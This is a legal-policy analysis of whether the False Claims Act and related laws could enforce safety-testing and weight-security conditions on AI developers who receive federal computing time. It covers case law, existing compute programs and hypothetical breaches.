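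Neither the Third nor the Fifth Circuit appears to have ruled on these challenges by early December 2026. Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett have said there are substantial arguments against qui tam suits, but in May the Supreme Court declined a chance to consider them.

If the challengers eventually won, the rest of the False Claims Act could survive. The Justice Department could still sue grantees based on agency referrals and its own investigations, but it would lose its largest source of new cases, and insiders would lose the financial reward for coming forward.

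### States, counties and companies

Jonathan Stevens accused his former employer, Vermont's environmental agency, of overstating the time its staff spent on federally funded projects so that it could collect more grant money. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out his suit in 2000. It held that relators can't use the Act to sue a state or a state agency, because a state is not a "person" who can be liable in such a suit.

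Public universities often claim that they are arms of their states and therefore have the same immunity. Courts decide this case by case, based on factors such as how much the state controls the university and whether the state would have to pay a judgment. A separate nonprofit that manages a public university's grants may not be immune even if the university is.

*Stevens* concerned suits by private people. Justice Ginsburg wrote separately that she understood it to leave open whether the federal government itself can sue a state under the Act. Public universities such as Maryland and Purdue have settled with the Justice Department, so no court had to decide that question in their cases. A whistleblower with evidence against a state university can still give it to the department or an inspector general, but if she can't sue, the Act doesn't entitle her to a share of what the government recovers.

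Local governments have no such immunity. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Cook County, Illinois v. United States ex rel. Chandler* (2003) arose from a $5 million federal grant to a county hospital in Chicago to study treatment for pregnant drug addicts. The grant's conditions included a plan for complying with federal rules on human research subjects. Janet Chandler ran the study for a nonprofit institute that had taken it over from the hospital. She alleged that the county and the institute had broken the grant's conditions, ignored the rules on human subjects, and submitted false reports about "ghost" subjects.

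The county argued that Congress had not meant to include local governments in 1863, when it was worried about war profiteers. It also argued that Congress must at least have excluded them in 1986, when it raised damages from double to triple, because courts normally presume that local taxpayers shouldn't pay punitive damages. The Court unanimously disagreed. American law already treated municipal corporations as persons in 1863, and the Court found it implausible that Congress had exempted them without saying so in the 1986 law, which was meant to strengthen the Act.

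The justices also noted that triple damages aren't purely punitive. Up to 30 percent of the recovery can go to the relator, and the Act doesn't separately compensate the government for lost interest. They didn't decide whether Chandler's allegations were true. She had claimed that she lost her job for reporting the fraud, but the trial court had dismissed that claim against the county because the institute was her employer.

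Private universities, hospitals and companies can't claim a state's immunity. If a state university and a private company received identical federal awards and made the same false certification, a whistleblower might be able to sue only the company.

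## Does computer time count as money or property?

Suppose a startup applies to a federal agency for 100,000 hours on the AI chips in the agency's supercomputer. It falsely certifies that it has tested its last model for dangerous abilities, and the agency grants the request. No money changes hands, and the startup never takes possession of a chip. It sends its programs over the internet and gets the results back. To sue under the False Claims Act for a false claim, a plaintiff would have to show that the startup requested "money or property", and the startup's lawyers would answer that it requested a service.

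None of the rulings discussed here decides whether computing time is property under the Act, so both sides would have to argue from cases about other benefits. The government has used the Act against people who obtained free hospital care, discounted radio licenses and unpaid postal service. It has also prosecuted an employee for taking computer time, but under a criminal law with broader wording.

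### Free hospital care

In 1955 James Borth, a veteran, applied for free treatment in a Veterans Administration hospital for a condition unrelated to his service. The law offered this care to veterans who couldn't afford to pay, and the hospital had to accept their sworn statements that they couldn't. Borth swore that he couldn't pay, although his application listed $6,000 in liquid assets and real estate worth $70,000, with a $16,000 mortgage. He received care worth $231.50.

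The government sued and lost in *United States v. Borth* (1959). The Tenth Circuit accepted that the care had value and cost the government a substantial amount, but held that the treatment Borth had asked for was neither money nor property. It relied on *United States v. McNinch* (1958), in which the Supreme Court held that an application for federal insurance on a home improvement loan was not a claim.

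The government won a very similar case in the Southern District of Florida, *United States v. Alperstein* (1960). Louis Alperstein, a veteran of the First World War, received $1,001 worth of free hospital care in 1956 and 1957. He reported $5,000 in ready assets, but he had more than $11,500 in his own name and over $50,000 more jointly with his wife. Judge Choate found him liable. He thought a claim could be a request for valuable services, because the Supreme Court had said only that a claim "normally" seeks money or property. He also thought Alperstein had requested property in any case, since a hospital patient expects food, drugs, linen and the use of medical equipment.

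Choate distinguished *McNinch* based on when the government loses money. The government pays nothing on an insured loan unless the borrower defaults, but it starts spending on a patient as soon as it admits him. The Fifth Circuit adopted Choate's opinion in *Alperstein v. United States* (1961) and expressly disagreed with *Borth*. Judge Cameron dissented, calling the Tenth Circuit's reasoning in *Borth* unanswerable.

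Later courts have followed each decision. In *United States v. Schmidt* (1962), the Eastern District of Wisconsin found *Borth* persuasive on free hospital care. But in *United States v. Douglas*, a court cited the Fifth Circuit's decision for the view that government property includes government services.

Both hospital cases predate the Act's current definition of a claim, which covers requests for "money or property". Congress wrote that definition in 2009, according to Arnold & Porter's *Where's the "Claim?"* (2020). It weakens Choate's first reason, because a judge can no longer say that a claim normally, but not always, seeks money or property. It doesn't affect his second reason, because Congress didn't say whether services can be property.

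The startup's case is harder than Alperstein's under that second reason, because the startup receives no food or drugs. The closest equivalent is probably the electricity that the agency buys and the startup's programs consume, though a judge might find that comparison a little strained. The Fifth Circuit also listed "facilities" among the things Alperstein received, and that word fits a supercomputer. The startup's request also causes the kind of immediate expense that Choate emphasized, although the agency would have bought the machine anyway.

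Even a court that followed *Borth* might let the agency recover something. In a later opinion, the Tenth Circuit said that the veterans' statute did not stop the government from charging a veteran who could afford his care. Similarly, the agency might be able to bill the startup for its computing time under ordinary contract law, without the Act's triple damages.

### Discounted radio licenses

Computing time is like radio spectrum in that the government grants the right to use it without handing over a physical object. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licenses to use certain frequencies and gives small businesses discounts called bidding credits. Large companies have allegedly used small ones as fronts to get these discounts.

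R.C. Taylor, a telecommunications lawyer, brought a qui tam suit over such a scheme. He alleged that the investor Mario Gabelli had used friends, relatives and associates as the supposed owners of small bidding companies. In one auction these companies won licenses worth about $285 million, with discounts of about $65 million. In *United States ex rel. Taylor v. Gabelli* (2004), the Southern District of New York allowed the main claims to proceed. Judge Scheindlin treated the discount as a payment from the federal treasury, so she didn't need to decide whether a license is property.

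Gabelli and affiliated companies settled in 2006 for $130 million, according to Phillips & Cohen's *Gabelli will pay $130 million to settle wireless auction fraud suit*. A Justice Department official said the settlement showed the government's determination to protect "valuable federal resources". Computing time is plainly a valuable federal resource, but the Act uses the term "property", which may be narrower.

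Scheindlin dismissed the claims against companies that had bid and lost, reasoning that a bid is an offer and doesn't itself demand money. The startup couldn't rely on that reasoning if the agency turned it down, because its application was a request for computing time rather than an offer. If computing time is property, the application was already a claim.

A much larger spectrum case reached the D.C. Circuit in 2022. Northstar and SNR, two companies with financing from the satellite broadcaster DISH, claimed to be very small businesses. With the discount, their winning bids of $13.3 billion would have cost about $10 billion. The FCC refused the discount because it found that DISH controlled both companies. A rival, Vermont National Telephone, alleged that they also hid agreements to transfer their spectrum to DISH.

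In *United States ex rel. Vermont National Telephone Company v. Northstar Wireless* (2022), the D.C. Circuit revived the suit, which a trial judge had dismissed. The companies argued that their alleged lies couldn't have mattered because the FCC had denied the discount. Judge Tatel answered that materiality depends on the effect a false statement could have had when the companies made it. An agency that catches the startup's lie before granting any computing time could use Tatel's reasoning. But this suit, too, was about billions of dollars in discounts, and the court didn't say whether a license is property.

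The spectrum cases will therefore help a plaintiff most if the agency normally charges for time on its machine. If outside users pay $3 an hour and the startup lies to get the time free, it has arguably obtained a $300,000 discount. If the agency never charges anyone, it is harder to show that the startup received a discount.

### Counterfeit stamps

The Justice Department recently applied the Act to mail delivery, a service that leaves the customer with nothing to keep. On May 1, 2026, it took over a suit in Arkansas against a direct-mail marketing company and its owner. According to Gibson Dunn, the department alleges that between June 2023 and August 2024 they used counterfeit first-class stamps, bought for as little as 11 cents each, on millions of mailings that the Postal Service delivered without being paid.

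If a court accepts that mail delivery is property, computing time should qualify too. But the government could also win by arguing that the company avoided paying postage it owed. The court could accept that argument without deciding that delivery is property, and the argument wouldn't help much against a startup that received free computing time and owed no fee.

In its defense, the startup could quote a footnote from *Griffith v. Conn*, a 2016 ruling in the Eastern District of Kentucky. A lawyer had compared his fee requests to asking a postal worker to check the postage on a holiday package, and the judge replied that a person mailing a package doesn't ask the government for "money or property". The remark wasn't necessary to the decision, and the judge was imagining an honest customer, but the honest customer and the counterfeiter request the same service.

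### A ballroom dancer at the Defense Intelligence Agency

Peter Collins, a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, used its classified computer system to produce a ballroom dance newsletter, mailing lists and a competition calendar that grew to 17 pages. Prosecutors charged him with converting government property, which roughly means treating it as his own. They calculated that he had also made at least 56,500 newsletter copies.

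The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Collins* (1995) held that the conversion statute covers computer time and storage. But the judges found no evidence that Collins had seriously interfered with the government's use of its computers, since nobody showed that he had kept a colleague from working. They upheld his conviction only because of the photocopies. Judge Sentelle dissented, arguing that when Congress revised the statute in 1948, it may not have meant to cover something as intangible as computer time.

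*Collins* is of limited help to a plaintiff. The conversion statute covers any "thing of value", and the judges relied on that phrase, which they thought could hardly have been broader and which the False Claims Act doesn't contain. They also quoted another court's view that "thing of value" covers more than "property". But they repeatedly called computer time "intangible property", so they apparently saw nothing odd in calling it property.

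The evidence should also be easier to find in a case about AI. Collins typed newsletters on a system with spare capacity, but a startup that occupies a large block of scarce chips for a month keeps other researchers from using them. The agency's list of rejected applicants would identify those researchers.

Time on a government machine is better viewed as property. The government owns the machine and can exclude anyone from it, and cloud companies sell similar time by the hour. If the agency lent the startup a truck for a month, few people would deny that the startup had requested property, even though it had to return the truck. The startup would answer that it never takes possession of the supercomputer, which the facility's staff keep running throughout. That answer is stronger if the agency runs the startup's jobs in a shared queue than if it reserves particular chips for the startup.

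None of these arguments makes the result predictable. An agency could avoid the problem by giving the startup money to buy computing time, because a request for that money would clearly be a claim. It could also state in the award that the time is federal property and give its dollar value. A court would probably treat that statement as relevant but not conclusive evidence, as it does when an agency declares that a condition is material.

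### Donated credits and university machines

Someone other than the government may own the computer. A cloud company might donate credits to a federal agency's program for researchers to spend on the company's computers, or a university might operate a computer that it bought with a federal grant. In such cases, a plaintiff would also have to show that the request for computer time has the required connection to the government.

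*Griffith* explains the two ways of showing this. Eric Conn was a lawyer who represented people seeking Social Security disability benefits. Two former employees of the Social Security Administration alleged that he had conspired with one of its judges to win benefits for undeserving clients. Conn asked the agency to approve his fees, which came out of the clients' benefits. He argued that he had made no claim on the government because the money belonged to his clients.

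The judge disagreed. A request for money or property presented directly to a federal officer, employee or agent is a claim "whether or not the United States has title to the money or property". The government doesn't have to lose anything. Only a request to a contractor, grantee or other recipient of federal funds has to involve federal support and a government program or interest.

On that reading, a startup that asks a federal agency for donated credits may be making a claim even though the cloud company supplies all the computing. The agency doesn't own the credits, but ownership doesn't matter under the Act. A defendant can cite appeals court decisions that describe a claim as a demand for the government's money. The Eastern District of Kentucky answered that those courts had either said this in passing or were reading the older version of the Act. Its reading fits the words of the statute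 better, but other courts don't have to follow it.

A plaintiff has a harder case if the startup applies to the cloud company itself, or to a private nonprofit that distributes the credits. The nonprofit might count as the government's agent. In 2019 the Second Circuit decided that the regional Federal Reserve Banks were federal agents when they made emergency loans, partly because Congress could change or withdraw their authority to lend. If the nonprofit isn't an agent, the False Claims Act covers the startup's request only if the government provided part of what the startup requested.

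The Supreme Court decided how small the government's share of the requested money can be in *Wisconsin Bell v. United States ex rel. Heath* (2025). Todd Heath, who audits telephone bills, alleged that Wisconsin Bell had overcharged schools under the E-Rate program, which subsidizes their phone and internet service. Telecommunications companies pay for most of the program, and a private nonprofit administers it. In 2014 the Fifth Circuit had ruled that requests for E-Rate money weren't claims, because the money was private.

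The Supreme Court unanimously held that Heath's suit could proceed, because the government had transferred more than $100 million from the Treasury into the fund. This was a small share of the total, but the Act requires only that the government provide "any portion" of the money requested. Pratt's Government Contracting Law Report (2025) describes the decision as extending liability to programs with both public and private funding. The Court didn't decide whether the requests would have been claims if all the money had been private.

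The decision is harder to apply to computing than to cash. E-Rate pays subsidies from a single pool, so nobody can separate the Treasury's dollars from the phone companies'. A computing program might offer time on a federal supercomputer and, separately, credits from several cloud companies. If the startup asks only for one company's donated credits, it can argue that the government provided no part of what it requested, even though the federal machine belongs to the same program. The plaintiff would have a better argument if the government paid for some of each company's credits.

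Indirect help from the government probably isn't enough to create a claim. In a 2012 case, a contractor billed a local public body that had raised money by issuing tax-exempt bonds. The tax exemption was in effect a federal subsidy, but the Third Circuit held that the contractor's bills weren't claims. It warned that the Act would otherwise cover fraud against anyone who receives federal money. So the government probably couldn't rely on a tax deduction the cloud company takes for its donation.

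A university's computer raises a similar problem. Suppose NSF paid for 60 percent of a machine and the university paid the rest. The university is a grantee, and the government has provided a portion of the property, so a false request to use the machine could be a claim. But the use must also serve a government program or interest. If the university promised NSF that it would reserve half the machine for researchers around the country, a startup that lies to get time on that half could be liable under the False Claims Act. If the startup lies to rent time on the university's own half, it probably hasn't made a false claim under the Act.

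Donated credits also make damages hard to prove. If the startup wastes credits that the agency received for free, the cloud company or the researchers who missed out may have lost much more than the government did. A plaintiff might then recover only penalties.

### Hiding a debt to the government

A plaintiff can avoid many of these difficulties by suing over what the startup owes instead of what it received. If the startup owes money, the court doesn't have to decide whether computing time is property. The Act also punishes anyone who knowingly uses a false record or statement material to an obligation to pay the government, or who knowingly conceals or improperly avoids such an obligation. Lawyers call this a reverse false claim because the fraud keeps money from reaching the government.

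In March 2026 a federal jury in South Carolina returned a $15 million verdict, not including trebling or penalties, against the contractor Fluor on this theory. According to Gibson Dunn, whistleblowers alleged that Fluor managed property for the government and knowingly avoided its obligation to pay for missing property. The verdict is encouraging for an agency that can't get its computing time back, because the missing property was gone too. However, the contract allegedly required Fluor to pay for that property.

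Without such a duty, the theory fails. The Act defines an obligation as an "established duty", which can arise from a grant, a contract or a regulation. In *United States ex rel. Palmer v. Tata Consulting Services* (2026), a relator alleged that Tata, an IT company, had avoided higher fees by bringing in foreign workers on cheap visas when their jobs called for more expensive H-1B visas. The Fifth Circuit said that the rules require an employer to pay only for the visas it requests. Tata would have owed the higher fees only if it had applied for H-1B visas, so its duty to pay them was "merely potential or contingent".

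The D.C., Second and Ninth Circuits had already reached the same conclusion in similar cases. Gibson Dunn argues that without this limit, the government could turn almost any licensing fee into a fraud case by saying the applicant should have filed a more expensive application. That seems right, because a company shouldn't owe triple damages for a fee that no rule required it to pay.

The wording of an award can therefore decide whether the startup has an obligation. Suppose the award says that if the startup trains a model without running certain safety tests, it "must pay the agency $3 for every chip-hour it used, within 30 days". The startup uses all 100,000 hours and skips the tests. It owes $300,000, even if no one at the agency knows. If it reports that it ran the tests, it makes a false statement to hide that debt.

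Suppose instead that, under the award, the agency "may impose a penalty of up to $300,000" for skipping the tests. The startup has broken the same condition, but it owes nothing until the agency imposes a penalty. The agency might choose $10,000 or no penalty at all. A false report would make a penalty less likely, but it wouldn't conceal an existing debt. In the Gabelli case, the Southern District of New York distinguished a present duty to pay from a potential liability or penalty.

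The FCC's auction rules contain both kinds of provision, as the D.C. Circuit described them in the Northstar case. A winning bidder that fails to pay owes a default payment equal to any shortfall when the FCC sells the license again, plus 15 percent of the bidder's own bid or the new winning bid, whichever is less. If a company breaks other rules, the FCC can seek a forfeiture penalty, but it must first give the company formal notice and start a separate proceeding. The default payment looks much more like an established duty than the forfeiture penalty does, even though nobody can calculate the amount until the second auction.

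The closest model for a computing award is another FCC rule. A small business that receives a bidding credit must repay some or all of it if, within five years, it sells the license to a company that didn't qualify for the credit or comes under such a company's control. In *O'Connor v. US Cellular Corporation* (D.D.C. 2026), two relators alleged that U.S. Cellular, then the country's fifth-largest mobile operator, secretly controlled a company called Advantage Spectrum, whose supposed head was a retiree in Florida. Advantage used nearly $113 million in credits to buy 124 licenses, then allegedly filed false reports with the FCC to hide who controlled it and avoid repaying the credits.

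On August 7, 2026, Judge Chutkan let the reverse false claim proceed, though the relators still have to prove their allegations. She also refused to dismiss the claim against Allison DiNardo, a businesswoman who allegedly helped run the scheme. DiNardo didn't owe the FCC the money, but the claim against her could proceed because she had allegedly caused others to make false statements about somebody else's debt. An investor who helps the startup write a false safety report could similarly be liable.

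Judge Scheindlin dismissed the reverse false claim against Gabelli because the money his companies had allegedly avoided paying was the same discount they had allegedly obtained by fraud. So a plaintiff probably can't relabel the lie in the startup's application as avoiding a fee. The repayment rule in *O'Connor* creates a separate duty that can arise years after the auction, and the relators sued over later false statements about it. A repayment clause in a computing award would work the same way. It would cover even a startup that applied honestly and started lying only after it had used the time.

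A case based on a repayment clause can still fail. If the clause applies only when "the agency determines" that the startup broke a condition, the startup can argue that it owed nothing before the agency decided. If the condition is vague, the startup can argue that it didn't know it owed anything. Courts also generally refuse to enforce clauses that set damages far above any plausible loss, so a price near the market rate for computing time is safer than a punitive one. The ideal clause would specify a test, a deadline and a price, and require payment without any action by the agency.

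## Would certifications make compute conditions enforceable?

The main federal programs that give away computing time ask recipients for short reports and open publication, but seldom for a signed statement of compliance. To attach safety conditions to AI developers' computing time, an agency would have to write most of the enforceable language itself. If it did this well, a developer that lied about its compliance could be liable under the False Claims Act, but one that only broke its promise to comply could not.

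### What programs require now

ACCESS, which NSF funds, lets US researchers use supercomputers at many sites for free. Companies can apply, but only for work they are prepared to publish openly. Its allocation policy bars projects from including collaborators on certain federal lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign organizations. A small or medium project gets up to half of its credits at the start. To get the rest, the lead researcher must submit a progress report of up to three pages on what the project has achieved and how it used the machines. A final report is due when the project ends.

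The policy contains no certification, repayment duty or reference to the False Claims Act. Users must also accept ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* online, but they acknowledge only that they have read it and accept their responsibilities. Violators may lose access, but this is a weak deterrent for someone who has already used all their hours.

A lie to ACCESS might violate the Act even without a certification, because the Act covers other false statements too. For example, a company that reports using its first credits for open climate research, when it was training a product for sale, is lying to get the second half of its credits. A certification would mainly make it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know the statement mattered. ACCESS has begun terminating the accounts of users connected to restricted organizations, which would help a plaintiff show that the rule about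 collaborators is material.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) offers researchers free computing time, models and data, some of it from companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). Bruch (2026) reports that NSF is giving the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run the operations center. The pilot was open to startups and small businesses with federal grants, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*.

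The pilot's terms resembled those of ACCESS. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* describes two short updates and a three-page final report. Teams were also expected to publish their results and make everything the project produced public, as far as possible. The published instructions don't appear to include a certification, a repayment duty or a reference to the Act.

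That demand for openness could conflict with a safety condition. Training a model produces weights, the numbers the model learns, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A team that followed the pilot's terms would tend to publish its weights, so an agency that wanted a developer to keep them secure would have to write an exception.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, comes closest to what an enforceable award would need. In July 2026 the department posted *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), which has two versions. One pays the recipient for reaching milestones, such as building a model, and the other covers the recipient's costs. Both require the recipient to deliver a signed certification that it has reviewed the data and software it used and has sufficient rights to them. The milestone version qualifies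 the statement about rights with "to its knowledge", which would make that statement harder to prove false.

Both versions also let the department recapture a payment if it finds a significant security risk, such as foreign influence, that it can't sufficiently reduce. Under the version that covers costs, a recipient must also refund any money it received beyond the government's share of allowable costs. Only this duty to refund is fixed enough to support a reverse false claim without a further decision by the department. The agreements don't appear to mention the False Claims Act, but a request for a milestone payment is plainly a claim under it.

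The main safety terms are in a sample data use agreement between the recipient and a national laboratory. The parties "will conduct red-team testing and a safety assessment" before they release a model that could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. Red-team testing means trying to make a model do harm. The parties also promise security controls suited to the model's sensitivity and logs detailed enough for a safety audit.

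These are promises about the future, like the city's in *Lynn*, and the sample agreement doesn't require anyone to certify later that the parties kept them. So a company must sign a statement about its data rights but not about its safety tests.

The best-known AI developers mostly supply computing power to the government rather than receive it. The 24 Genesis agreements in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) are memoranda of understanding, which normally record an intention to cooperate and don't award anything. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By July 2026, partners had committed more than $800 million in support to the Genesis Mission, including computing resources and credits, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The government can't enforce conditions on a compute award against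 a company that only supplies computing power.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to enforce conditions on government computing time through the False Claims Act. The closest official texts, such as the General Services Administration's draft clauses, are about AI that the government buys.

### Five ways to break a $20 million award

An agency might give a developer 10 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of a GPU, the kind of chip used to train most AI models. At $2 an hour, the award would be worth $20 million and would keep about 1,140 chips running for a year.

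The developer must keep its weights encrypted at two listed sites, run three named safety tests before it releases the model, and never use the model to build tools for cyberattacks. The agency provides the compute hours in four equal blocks worth $5 million each, the first in response to the application and each of the others in response to a signed progress report. If the developer releases the model without running the tests, it must repay $2 for every hour it used, within 30 days.

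The estimates below assume that the plaintiff can prove knowledge and materiality, and that a court accepts computing time as property where the claim depends on it.

| Breach | Liability under the Act | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| A lie in the application | Likely | About $60.1 million, or under $115,000 if the agency can't prove a loss |
| An honest promise, later broken | Absent | $0, though the developer may owe $20 million as an ordinary debt |
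| A false progress report that releases more hours | Likely | About $15 million to $30 million |
| A false final report that avoids repayment | Likely | About $60 million |
| A breach after the last report | Absent, or doubtful if a repayment duty continues | $0, or up to about $60 million |

In its application, the developer states that it already encrypts its weights at both sites. It has never encrypted any, and the executive who signs the application knows this. Her lie is about a present fact, and it can make all four of the developer's requests for compute hours false claims. If the agency would have rejected an honest application, it can argue that it lost the full $20 million. Tripling that loss and adding four penalties would bring the total to about $60.1 million. Past research settlements suggest that the developer might settle for $30 million to $40 million.

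The developer's best defense would be to argue that the agency would simply have told it to turn on the encryption. If the court agreed and found no loss, the plaintiff would recover only the penalties, between $57,232 and $114,476. The developer could also try to subtract the value of what the government received from the damages. That value would be small if the developer kept the model, and larger if it gave the agency research results or the right to use the model.

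When the developer applies, it honestly promises to run the safety tests. After it has used its last compute hours, a rival announces a similar model, and the developer releases its own without running the tests. If it admits this to the agency, it owes $20 million under the repayment clause, but it hasn't defrauded anyone.

The case would be more complicated if the developer had broken its promise earlier, for example by moving its weights to an unlisted site halfway through and then requesting another block without mentioning the move. A plaintiff could argue that the request implied compliance, but that argument is doubtful if the request contains only a number of hours.

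The false progress report removes this doubt. After two blocks, the developer reports that no copy of the weights has left the listed sites, although the signer knows that engineers have copied them to an unencrypted server elsewhere. The agency then releases the third block. The plaintiff can claim at least that block, about $15 million after trebling. If the agency would have ended the award on learning the truth, the loss also includes the fourth block, which brings the total to about $30 million. The first two blocks shouldn't count because the developer obtained them honestly.

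In the fourth case, the developer releases the model untested and then states in its final report that it ran all three tests. It already owes the $20 million set by the clause and is lying to hide that debt, so the plaintiff can bring a reverse false claim for that amount. The claim would probably fail if the clause said only that the agency "may demand repayment".

The last breach happens a year after an accurate final report, when the developer uses the model to build a cyberattack tool for a client. The developer makes no further statement to the government, and the repayment clause covers only untested releases. The agency could have made the clause cover the forbidden use as well for five years, much as the FCC does with its bidding credits. The developer could then be liable without making a false report, but the plaintiff would have to prove that the developer knew it owed the money,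 which is harder when it has signed nothing since the breach.

A developer that skips the tests owes $20 million if it admits this and may owe $60 million if it lies, although the untested model is equally dangerous in both cases. The Act gives developers a strong reason to tell the truth, but only the repayment clause gives them a financial reason to run the tests.

### How to draft the award

The agency should ask the developer to state what it has done or is doing, not just promise future action. It could turn the Genesis promise of red-team testing into a certificate such as: "On May 4 the developer ran version 2 of the three listed tests on the model identified below. The attached file contains every result."

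The certificate should identify the model by its hash, a short code that is calculated from the model's file and changes if the file changes. Otherwise the developer could test a cautious version and release a different one. The agency should also leave the original promises in the contract, so that it can still sue for breach.

The developer should sign a new certificate before each block of hours, because an earlier one doesn't cover later conduct. Smaller blocks would limit how much a developer could obtain before its next certificate, but they would require more paperwork. ACCESS already holds back half of a project's credits until a report arrives, so researchers are used to a similar requirement. The agency must also be willing to refuse incomplete certificates, because accepting them would weaken its case that the certifications are material.

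Someone who knows the facts should sign the certification, because a chief executive may honestly certify security she has never examined. The agency could require a second signature from the engineer who controls the model weights, and a list of the people who checked each statement. NIH did something similar when it required a senior employee at the Cleveland Clinic to attest personally to the clinic's disclosures.

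The award should state the value of an hour of computing time. This would give the court a starting point for damages and some evidence that the government gave away something valuable. According to ACCESS, many sites in its network also sell computing time to industry, and their prices would be good evidence for the agency to use instead of inventing a number.

The developer's records may be the only proof of what happened. The sample Genesis agreements require recipients to keep research records for three years after the final report, and the data use agreement requires logs but sets no period for keeping them. A plaintiff may be able to sue up to ten years after a violation, so the award should require the developer to keep test results, file hashes and access logs for at least that long. These records take up little space compared with the model's training data.

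Finally, the repayment duty should be fixed and proportionate. If the developer used only 1 million of its 10 million hours on the model it released untested, a demand for all $20 million could look like a penalty a court should refuse to enforce. A demand for $2 million, the value of the hours used on that model, would be much easier to defend.

### Objections

Arguably, nobody knows how to define a safe model precisely enough for a fraud case. For example, the sample Genesis agreements include optional wording that a model must "demonstrate capabilities for interpretability, control, and robustness", and honest engineers could disagree about whether a model meets that standard. Having developers certify that they ran specific tests would largely solve this legal problem, but a developer could then truthfully certify that it ran useless tests.

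An agency would have to replace its tests as models improve. Under the sample Genesis agreements, both sides must sign any significant change, so a developer could refuse a harder test halfway through an award. The agency could avoid this by reserving the right to update the tests before each block, with enough notice for the developer to prepare.

Many violations are also hard for outsiders to see. Staff at a government supercomputer can see which accounts used which chips, but they can't see what happens to the weights after the developer copies them to its own servers. The Energy Department's sample terms allow site visits and access to records, which would help if officials knew where to look. If they didn't, the government would depend on insiders to report violations.

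The Act gives insiders a good reason to come forward. If a developer paid $60 million and the government had joined the case, the whistleblower would normally receive $9 million to $15 million. But an engineer at a successful startup may own shares worth more than that, which would lose value in a scandal. The reward also depends on private suits surviving, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld them only on a narrow ground in *Zafirov*.

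The sample Genesis agreements forbid recipients from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees from lawfully reporting fraud to federal investigators. Protection against retaliation is less certain. Section 4712 covers employees of federal contractors and grantees, but the Energy Department describes these agreements as neither procurements nor grants. An engineer might therefore have to rely on the False Claims Act's narrower protection.

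No payment can undo the release of a dangerous model. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, thousands of people may copy them within days, while a fraud case can take years. The threat of a judgment will deter only a developer that expects to be caught and cares about the money. A company the size of Google could easily pay $60 million, and a startup that had spent its funding might pay almost nothing.

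If the developer trains the model on a government machine, the agency could keep the weights there until it has seen the test results, or run the tests itself. This would work better than relying on certificates alone because it would prevent some releases that a fraud case could only punish. The certificates would still be useful after the weights leave the machine, when the agency can no longer control them directly.

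Political abuse is harder to guard against. Each administration chooses which conditions to write and which companies to investigate. The Trump administration has used the Act against diversity programs, and another administration could use it against developers whose models give answers it dislikes. The Justice Department could also protect a favored developer by asking a court to dismiss a whistleblower's suit, and the court would nearly always agree.

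Narrow certificates provide some protection. Officials can't easily turn a statement that a developer ran three named tests into a dispute about the model's politics, and a court would still have to decide whether the statement was false. But a developer may settle even a weak case to avoid years of litigation, and an administration could still choose not to investigate its allies, however precise the wording. Supporters of these conditions should therefore consider how a government they distrust would use them.

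The conditions would tend to attract developers that already intended to comply and do little to restrain the others, which might decline the award. Suppose a careful developer fears a 5 percent chance of losing $60 million over an honest dispute. Its expected loss is $3 million, so it should still accept computing time worth $20 million unless compliance costs more than $17 million. A developer that plans to skip the tests would do better to rent chips commercially.

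That limitation is most serious for the largest developers, which can pay for their own chips. The conditions would mostly reach universities and smaller companies, unless chips became so scarce that even large developers wanted time on the government's machines. The conditions could still be worthwhile, because an agency has good reason not to give public computing time to anyone who won't test the result. But they would be a poor substitute for safety rules that apply to every developer.

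### Other ways to punish a false certificate

The government can punish a lie without using the False Claims Act. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone requested money or property, so they can avoid the argument over whether computing time counts as either. The statute could cover the lie in the application and both false reports.

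Prosecutors must prove the lie beyond a reasonable doubt, and carelessness isn't enough. If they decline the case, a whistleblower can't bring it. Still, the executive who signs the certificate may fear prison much more than a judgment her company would pay. The agency should cite section 1001 directly above the signature.

The Administrative False Claims Act, which Congress passed in December 2024 to strengthen a little-used law from 1986, lets agencies pursue smaller cases themselves with the Justice Department's approval. It covers requests for services as well as for money and property, so it suits computing time better than the main Act does. An agency can seek up to double the amount of a claim, plus a penalty. It can also seek a penalty for some false written statements that obtained nothing, if the signer expressly certified that they were true. A certificate could therefore make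 a false final report punishable even if the award imposed no duty to repay.

The law is limited to claims of $1 million or less. Each $5 million block in the example is too large, but the agency could release the hours in 20 blocks of 500,000, worth $1 million each, and collect a certificate for each block. Whistleblowers would have no right to sue or share the recovery. A developer might also demand a jury trial, citing *SEC v. Jarkesy*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud are entitled to one.

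An agency could debar a developer for breaking an honest promise to test its model, or for misusing the model after its last report, even though the False Claims Act covers neither breach. The sample Genesis agreements apply the government-wide debarment rules, which let an agency exclude a company from federal awards and contracts for a sufficiently serious breach, even if the company never lied. The exclusion generally lasts no more than three years.

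Debarment recovers no money, and it would worry a large developer with many federal contracts much more than a startup with private investors. But the government might be reluctant to debar a large developer if agencies used its models every day and had no easy replacement.
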